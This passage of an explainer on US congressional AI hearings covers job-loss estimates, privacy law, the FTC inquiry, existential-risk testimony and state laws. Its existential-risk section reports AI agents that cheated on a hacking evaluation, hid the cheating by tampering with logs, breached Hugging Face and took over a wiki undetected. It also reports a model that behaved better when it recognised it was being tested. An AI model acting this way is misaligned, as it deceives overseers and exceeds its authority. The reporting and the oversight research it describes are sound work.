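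Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, thought the public debate had gone further than the research supported. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), he reviewed dozens of studies. One followed 5,179 customer support agents as their employer gave them an AI assistant. They resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced improved by roughly 34 percent. But such gains on particular tasks rarely showed up in pay or employment. Rinehart concluded that the evidence did not yet support fears of greater inequality, though he accepted that people worry about a few firms capturing the gains. He also cited a scenario in which workers get a smaller share of a much larger economy and still earn more than before.

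Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked Rinehart and West which indicators Congress should watch. According to *Senator Blunt Rochester Presses Witnesses on AI's Potential Benefits for Workers*, from the senator's office, Rinehart chose unemployment in the industries most affected by AI. West chose layoffs and jobs that employers turn into self-employment, which leaves people with fewer benefits and a higher tax burden.

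Framing affects how people interpret self-employment figures. Seven weeks later, Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at the free-market Mercatus Center, told the HELP subcommittee that solo self-employment had risen 20 percent since early 2024 in the occupations most exposed to AI and had not changed in the least exposed. She suggested that AI was making it cheaper to work independently. West would see the same trend as a loss of protections. The figures fit both views because they do not show whether people left to start a business or had nowhere else to go, and Palagashvili herself called them descriptive.

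Legislators' views did not always split along party lines. Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, shared much of Scott's optimism, but said of families and workers that AI could not "just be happening around them or to them," according to Senator Angela Alsobrooks's office (2026). The day before, Anthropic had announced an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy, as PBS News reported in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026).

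### A bill to count AI layoffs

Hawley and Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) treated their partnership as a sign that both parties were worried about jobs even as the Trump administration promoted AI. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the combined results for Congress and the public.

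The reports would cover employees laid off because AI had taken over their work, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers. They would also cover positions left unfilled because of AI, and hiring and retraining that resulted from it, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. Companies would have 30 days after each quarter to file, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, which describes the bill as applying to public companies.

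Counting unfilled positions is a strength of the bill, because a company can shrink without dismissing anyone. But the bill relies on employers to explain their own staffing decisions. Fox News pointed out that the Labor Department would need a way to check the reports, and that smaller businesses might not have to file them. Employers may also have reasons to misreport the cause. West testified that blaming AI lets a company present cuts as the result of investing in technology. A company that fears bad publicity could instead attribute them to weak sales. There may often be no single cause, for example when a firm loses customers, buys AI software and lays off 50 people in the same quarter.

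Banks and Hickenlooper's AI Workforce PREPARE Act would instead collect information by adding questions about AI to existing federal surveys and letting AI developers volunteer data on how people use their products. It would not require individual companies to explain their layoffs. In August 2026, Ascott reported in the workplace publication Allwork.Space that the bill was still with the HELP Committee.

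### The estimate of nearly 100 million jobs

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report that the HELP Committee's Democratic staff prepared for Bernie Sanders in October 2025, warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. This is the largest estimate in the debate. It would be around 60 percent of all jobs, since about 160 million people work in the United States.

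To get the figure, the staff asked ChatGPT to review federal descriptions of each occupation's tasks and estimate what share of workers AI and automation could replace in ten years. The estimates included 89 percent of fast food and counter workers, 64 percent of accountants and 40 percent of registered nurses. Applied to the number of people in each occupation, the estimates came to about 97 million jobs.

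This method is weak at nearly every step. ChatGPT had no special knowledge of the next ten years, and a different question or a newer model might have produced quite different percentages. The staff did not test whether the method would have predicted what happened in an earlier decade. They also inferred job losses too readily from the tasks that software could do. If software can do half of an accountant's tasks, a firm may employ fewer accountants, or it may sell more accounting at a lower price. Employers also need time to pay for the technology, reorganize around it and satisfy regulators. The total leaves out any new jobs, and is better understood as a rough guess about what machines might be able to do than as a forecast of unemployment.

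Sanders proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large companies and seats for workers on corporate boards. Someone could reject the estimate of job losses and still support these measures as ways to share the gains. Even if the estimate is right, a shorter week might not be enough.

### What the figures show so far

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs. The labor market was weak, but unemployment was far below the 10–20 percent in Hawley's statement, though about four years remain in the period the statement covers.

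Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. West cited 55,000 for 2025, which is a similar monthly rate and about 5 percent of the job cuts employers announced that year. Both figures rely on the reasons employers gave, and nobody has established that AI caused each layoff. The true number could be lower if companies blame AI for ordinary cuts, or higher if they don't disclose AI's role.

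Goldman also sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but it estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. That figure can't simply be subtracted from the layoff total, because it measures extra jobs at one time and the layoffs are added up over three and a half years. Laid-off graphic designers are also unlikely to become electricians quickly.

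Counting layoffs could miss AI's main effect on jobs, which may be on people whom companies never hire. Rinehart considered a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen perhaps the strongest on this question. It found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment among older workers rose by 6–9 percent. Palagashvili noted that unemployment among the young workers had not risen correspondingly, which suggests slower hiring rather than layoffs. Clark considered slower hiring the greatest long-term danger, because a company that hires no junior developers will eventually run short of senior ones.

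Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. The Budget Lab at Yale found no strong evidence of an effect in the data behind the monthly jobs reports. Occupations exposed to AI also differ in other ways, such as how much companies overhired during the pandemic. Palagashvili cited research showing that hiring in many of these occupations began to fall in spring 2022, six to eight months before ChatGPT came out. Rinehart offered another explanation, in which AI causes the harm without replacing workers, because applicants use it to send out applications in bulk and employers then struggle to pick out good candidates who have no track record.

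A Danish study of 25,000 workers found effects on pay and hours close to zero and could rule out large ones. But its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots, so it provides little evidence about agents that can complete a whole assignment. Official American statistics also have problems. When the Census Bureau broadened one survey question in November 2025, the share of firms reporting AI use immediately rose from 10 to 17 percent.

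There is therefore some evidence of displacement for young workers in certain occupations, but not across the economy. Stalled hiring also fits poorly with a general labor shortage, though hospitals may still be short of nurses. Employment figures don't show who benefits from AI's economic gains. Rinehart cited a study of more than 12,000 European and American firms in which AI raised productivity by 4 percent. Workers at the firms using AI earned more, but medium and large firms got most of the benefit and the smallest saw no clear effect.

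### Four privacy complaints

People make at least four separate complaints about AI and privacy, though legislators often talk about them as one problem. A law can address one complaint without addressing the others.

| Complaint | Who is harmed | Who gets the blame | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train models on personal data | Anyone whose posts, photos or records are online | AI developers | Consent, a right to opt out, limits on collection |
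| Companies keep what users tell chatbots | Users, especially those who confide medical or legal problems | Companies that run chatbots | Limits on storing, sharing and reusing conversations |
| AI infers facts that a person never disclosed | Anyone who leaves ordinary data behind, such as shopping records | Advertisers, data brokers, insurers and employers | Limits on what anyone may do with the result |
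| The state uses AI to watch people | The public, especially people whom officials single out | Police and intelligence agencies, and the brokers that sell to them | Warrants and bans on certain uses |

A developer can delete a person's web page from its files, but training has already adjusted billions of weights, and the model may still reproduce parts of the text. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman said that people should at least be able to opt out of having companies like his use their data, though an opt-out helps only people who know that a company has their data.

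Chatbot users hand over personal information themselves. Federal health privacy law requires doctors to keep a patient's symptoms confidential, but it generally does not cover a consumer chatbot when a user describes the same symptoms to it. Courts can also demand the conversations. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

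Consent to data collection does not protect people from what software can infer from the data. A shopper may agree to let a store record her purchases of vitamins and unscented lotion without expecting software to conclude that she is pregnant. She had no chance to withhold that fact because no one asked her for it. A rule therefore has to restrict the conclusion or its use, for instance by forbidding an employer to act on it.

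State surveillance has a different legal history, because the Constitution limits searches by the government but generally not by companies. Agencies can get around some of those limits by buying data from brokers, and AI makes it easier to search the huge datasets they buy. In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases. Both parties were divided on the bill, and the Senate did not pass it.

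### Why the United States has no general privacy law

On July 11, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant". Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, said adding AI to existing data collection was like putting fuel on a campfire in a windstorm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that AI can infer intimate facts from data that seems harmless. Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, wanted companies to collect only the data they need. Morgan Reed, representing app developers, asked for one national standard so that small firms would not have to follow different rules in every state.

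Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, also supported a federal privacy law in principle, but said it had to be the right one and must not hold back American technology. Nearly everyone in the debate can agree with that, but Congress has still not passed a bill, mainly because of disputes over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break it.

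In 2022, a House committee approved a compromise, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2. It never reached the House floor, partly because Californians did not want to lose their state's protections and Cantwell considered the enforcement too weak. In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have replaced most state privacy laws with a single standard for businesses and given consumers a right to sue in many cases. House Republican leaders objected, and in June the committee canceled its markup just before the scheduled start. The bill had already stalled when Cantwell used her July hearing to make the case for it.

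Delay has made agreement on a national privacy law harder. About 20 states now have general privacy laws. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a national standard, but it also gives more people protections that a weak standard would take away. Federal law covers particular subjects, such as medical records, credit reports and children under 13, and leaves gaps between them.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has been in force since 2018. Under it, any organization, whatever its industry, needs a legal basis to process personal data. People can ask to see their data, correct it or have it erased, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. In 2023, Italy's regulator used the law to block ChatGPT for about a month, until OpenAI told users more about its use of data and gave them a way to object to the use of their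 data for training.

Even so, the regulation addresses the four complaints unevenly. It covers conversations with chatbots and many inferences about identifiable people. Developers can sometimes train on personal data without consent if they show a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The regulation does not cover national security, and the police follow a separate law. The main difference from the United States is that European regulators can start from a general duty instead of first having to find a statute that fits.

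### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually relies on a statute, written long before modern AI, that prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives people if, for example, it promises to delete their conversations but keeps them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2021, the FTC used this law to make the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures.

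In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and what they do with personal information from conversations. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a broader inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

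The FTC has not announced any violations in this inquiry. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and a company that clearly discloses an intrusive practice may avoid a charge of deception. The inquiry could improve how companies treat their customers' data without addressing state surveillance.

### Why these harms fit existing institutions better

Existing congressional committees, federal agencies and laws already cover both job loss and privacy violations. The HELP Committee can hold a hearing on employment, the Labor Department can add a question to a survey, and federal law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The Commerce Committee oversees the FTC, which can question a company about a broken promise under a law that Congress passed generations ago. In a letter before the June hearing, the Taxpayers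 Protection Alliance, a free-market group, called on Congress to address "real-world harms through existing legal frameworks" and to reject burdensome new regulation (*TPA Urges Senate Banking Committee to Embrace Pro-Innovation AI Policies*, 2026).

That approach works best when someone has already suffered an identifiable injury. A laid-off worker can claim unemployment benefits, and a regulator can order a company to delete data. Congress can amend a rule if the results show it was wrong.

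There are no such statistics or routine claims for loss of control. The FTC can investigate whether a company misled customers about its safeguards, but the consumer protection law gives it no general power to decide whether a developer may train a more capable model. Compensation would also come too late if people could no longer switch a system off. A regulator would have to act before the harm, using tests and forecasts that experts dispute, and Congress would have to give it that power.

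## How is the existential threat argued in politics, and does it crowd out other harms?

Legislators who want to act before AI escapes human control have to rely on an argument about the future. Daniel Kokotajlo made that argument on September 30, 2026, to a Senate homeland security subcommittee that Hawley chairs. He used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI. He resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

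### The case in five minutes

Kokotajlo's opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build superintelligence, and they plan to get there by automating AI research.
2. Today's AI systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, and sometimes hide it.
3. Tests will reveal less and less about this, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.
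4. If companies automate research anyway, people will depend on AI systems to explain what is happening, and may not notice a misaligned system until it is too late.

He said that models already write almost all the code at these companies, and that the companies have begun training them to do the rest of the research. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of full automation by the end of 2028, after which people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI.

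In five minutes, Kokotajlo said that misaligned systems would transform the economy and become part of the military, but he did not explain how they would go on to kill people or take power permanently. A listener could accept all four steps and still doubt that they would lead to extinction.

One of the two remedies he recommended was much more transparency. By his account, several groups of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, and one had seriously compromised the company's infrastructure. But OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigate only one incident and gave it six days on site.

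The other remedy was to move computing power away from automating research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development. He suggested cutting this share to 10 percent, for example, and using the rest for customers, safety research and lower prices. That would initially leave researchers with a fifth of the computing power they have now, but the effect would wear off unless the limit tightened. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, the 10 percent share would match the amount it uses for research today in about a year and a half. Someone would also have to decide which research the limit covers, since an experiment on why agents deceive people could help with both safety and capabilities.

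### What the other witnesses added

The committee's official page, *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the hearing's subject as securing the homeland against attacks by AI agents. The central example was the breach of Hugging Face in July. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the breach. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the breach an offshoot of that larger effort.

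Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. He thought companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years, and recommended independent testing throughout development instead of only before release. He also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, focused on who should pay for damage. State negligence and product liability law may already cover some incidents, but criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software. For deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, he favored strict liability, under which a developer pays even if nobody can show it was careless. Hawley likewise told companies, "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability gives a developer a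 reason to prevent a hospital outage, but it does less to prevent a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it and perhaps no court would remain to order payment.

Sam Altman declined to attend, according to Hawley. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. Most Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

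### How far to trust the forecasts

Few people dispute that the companies want to automate AI research, but insiders have been wrong about the timing before. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027, though he now guesses it will take longer.

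Forecasters with good records on other subjects have been far less worried. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked experts and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier prediction contests, to debate these risks for months in 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the median AI expert, and debate barely narrowed the gap.

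But these forecasters have since underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The error weakens the case for relying on the forecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, though it doesn't show that those estimates are wrong, because extinction depends on much more than mathematical skill. Congress often takes several years to pass a law, so it has reason to start now if automation has even a modest chance of arriving before 2029.

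Automation might also speed up AI progress much less than Kokotajlo fears, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use scarce chips. A thousand automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. His second remedy, taking chips away from researchers, depends on the same bottleneck, since it slows them down only if they need the chips.

### AI as a normal technology

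Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread over decades because organizations change slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish between what a system can do and how much power people give it. In their view, a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would usually fail in small ways first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They regard deception by models as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

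The hearing provided some support for this. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had taken the old precaution of changing its default passwords. However, a person was directing the attack, so it provides little evidence about an AI agent that acts against its own operators.

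The Hugging Face breach fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor's readers could call it a containment failure, in which a company set thousands of agents to hacking without adequate barriers. Kokotajlo emphasized that the agents recognized their actions were outside the assigned task and went ahead. Either description would justify better barriers.

The two sides differ more over where AI would do the damage. A hospital may take years to trust a new system, and regulators may have to approve it. A developer that uses its own model to design the next one has no outside customer to convince and, in the United States, generally needs no regulator's permission. So the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect gives less protection inside an AI company than almost anywhere else. Their argument is stronger once the new model has been built, because a misaligned system would still need money,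 machinery or human help to do lasting harm.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Kokotajlo predicted that a model's behavior in tests will soon provide "almost no evidence" of what it will do in new situations. Research partly supports this prediction. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and it took fewer covert actions when it wrote this, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognizing the test.

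"Almost no evidence" still seems too strong. Developers can monitor real use and build tests from it, and misbehavior during a test is evidence even if the model detected the test. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. But Kokotajlo said that the agents had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably on alignment tests beforehand, so the tests meant to catch this problem had missed it.

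Reading a model's reasoning is another way to check it, but this check may also be weakening. Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicate in a form people cannot clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not fully understand. Developers could train another model to translate, but he considered that approach brittle.

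Some of the known incidents were not noticed quickly. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki for two months, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. No monitoring system caught this, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet. If failures keep occurring as limited accidents, developers and regulators can learn from each one. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots". The existential argument requires at least one failure that is both hidden and irreversible, and past incidents can't establish how likely that is.

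### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many critics suspect the motives behind these warnings. Describing a product as powerful enough to end the world may impress investors. A company can also use fear to obtain rules that it already follows but smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules built around requirements it said it already met. At the same time, a political fund that OpenAI's president finances was spending money to oppose state regulation, as The Next Web reported.

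This is a good reason to examine the companies' proposals closely, but it explains the warnings less well. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now wants the government to cut the company's research. Altman used his 2025 testimony to oppose the government approval he had earlier requested, which is hard to explain as an attempt to profit from fear. The warnings could also serve the companies' interests and still be true. Kokotajlo suggested telling a real slowdown from a public relations exercise by checking whether progress toward automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI slows.

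The charge that warnings of existential risk are marketing became harder to defend on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. In a post on X, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives spoke more mildly in public than in private. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

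Two current employees then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He later clarified that current models pose a low risk and that the concern is about future systems able to improve themselves. Marks, another Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, said that concern tends to increase with seniority. Marks attributed the decision to continue to commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first.

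These statements are good evidence of what some people inside the companies believe, which is what Coxon set out to report, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct. Anthropic's founders started the company out of concern about AI safety, so it probably attracts people who already thought the danger was serious. Hubinger's 10 percent is a judgment that nobody can check against past cases.

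Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. One was a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The September post was different partly because senior colleagues publicly agreed and partly because so many people saw it. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the post had more than 150 million views within two days, and complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger.

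### How Washington responded

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said AI needed to flourish. Hawley cited the warnings to support an inquiry into OpenAI's breach (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In 2025, Ted Cruz had treated regulation as the main threat to American leadership, but *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that he pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks".

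Others were unmoved. Trump said he had no concerns about human extinction. An anonymous senior Democrat on a congressional committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as well-written tweets expressing fear of data centers and change. He thought competition and open communication between industry and government could reduce the risks sufficiently, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Michael's department was also in a dispute with Anthropic. It had labeled the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and the department was moving its classified work to other suppliers.

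On September 16, Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) had reported the plan a week earlier. The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. The briefing was scheduled to last one hour and included nobody from the AI companies, whereas executives had been prominent in Schumer's forums in 2023. All three speakers were already worried about AI, so senators were unlikely to hear the case for AI as a normal technology.

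*MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Tegmark was convinced lawmakers were taking the danger more seriously, and that he called for an "FDA for AI". According to *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (CBS News), Sanders and Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had also appeared at the same conference on putting humans first.

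Politicians agreed that something must be done but not on what to do. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, preferred a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The talks had stalled by September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

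### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have worried since at least 2023 that talk of a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial in Nature, argued that the doomsday story lets company executives and technologists dominate the debate, at the expense of people already affected by biased or intrusive systems. Critics worry that the public might care less about present harms or that legislators might spend less time on them.

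Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how warnings of existential risk affect the public. Their PNAS article, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterward. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

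Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them considerably more overall. This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, in which each new worry replaces an older one.

The experiments are limited because participants read only a few headlines, a mild treatment compared with weeks of news about a resignation. The effects might differ after months of repetition. The participants were also members of the public, not legislators. Someone answering a survey can be very worried about everything, but a committee has limited time, so an afternoon spent on rogue agents leaves less time for data brokers.

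The evidence on legislators is thinner, but it shows little sign that talk of extinction has displaced other subjects. The privacy bill of 2022 stalled for unrelated reasons. In May 2025, senators on the Commerce Committee barely mentioned catastrophe and talked mostly about competing with China. At the height of the alarm in September 2026, the House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centers. If anything was crowding out privacy and jobs, it was more likely competition with China than extinction.

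Members also discuss the existential threat and other harms together. At the "Rogue AI" hearing, Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, spoke about AI-powered fraud and harm to children. Blumenthal promoted a bill for federal testing that covers loss of control alongside damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. These are individual examples, and a proper test of crowding out would count hearings, questions and bills on each subject before and after a surge of alarm.

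The way Congress organizes its work could still crowd out other harms. Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, and the anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked the idea because a new panel could "do that work for me". If the labor and banking committees relied on the new panel and stopped building their own expertise, their subjects might be neglected if that panel focused mainly on loss of control. A panel with a broad mandate could instead give those subjects more attention than they get now.

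### What the polls measure

In a poll published on October 8, 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

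The 73 percent do not necessarily expect a catastrophe. The total includes people who are only somewhat concerned, and a person who thinks extinction has a 1 percent chance could reasonably be "very concerned". Pollsters also usually get fewer mentions of a danger when they ask people to list their worries unprompted, because naming it in a question brings it to mind. The AP-NORC question is ambiguous in a different way, since someone may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, electricity bills or children's homework.

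Even specialists' estimates of existential risk change with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10 percent for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, although this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

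A consistent direction across many such questions is therefore more informative than a difference of a few points between them. Our World in Data compared five surveys with different wording and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. Legislators can't learn from these results whether voters would accept slower medical research or more expensive software in exchange for a limit on AI, because pollsters would have to ask about that trade directly.

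## What laws have the hearings produced or proposed?

Congress has not passed a law that sets safety rules for frontier models. The hearings have instead led to a series of proposals, and three states have written their own laws. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models, including one that would let it limit how fast their capabilities grow.

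### From a license to a testing program

In September 2023, four months after Altman asked for a licensing agency, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. It called for an independent body to license companies that developed the most sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in risky settings such as facial recognition. It would also have let people harmed by AI sue the developer, and barred AI companies from using the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress never voted on the framework. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the foreign policy think tank CSIS, the federal government later came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state rules for frontier AI.

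The two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test data before it decides how to regulate. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program for the most advanced systems, and companies that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Testers would attack each model to find its weaknesses. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a company could not put an advanced system on the market until it met the program's safety criteria.

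The bill leaves permanent oversight to a later plan, which the department would have to base on the test results and send to Congress within 360 days. As introduced, the bill lists some of the behaviors the plan must cover, including self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, and asks for recommendations on licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department could even recommend nationalization to prevent or manage superintelligence. MIRI, whose chief executive spoke at Schumer's 2023 forum, welcomed this as a sign that the senators took the danger seriously.

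The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and stayed there. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that the summer's incidents with rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Senate has not voted on it.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

Meanwhile, three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).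 Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). All three laws rely mainly on disclosure and outside checks rather than advance approval.

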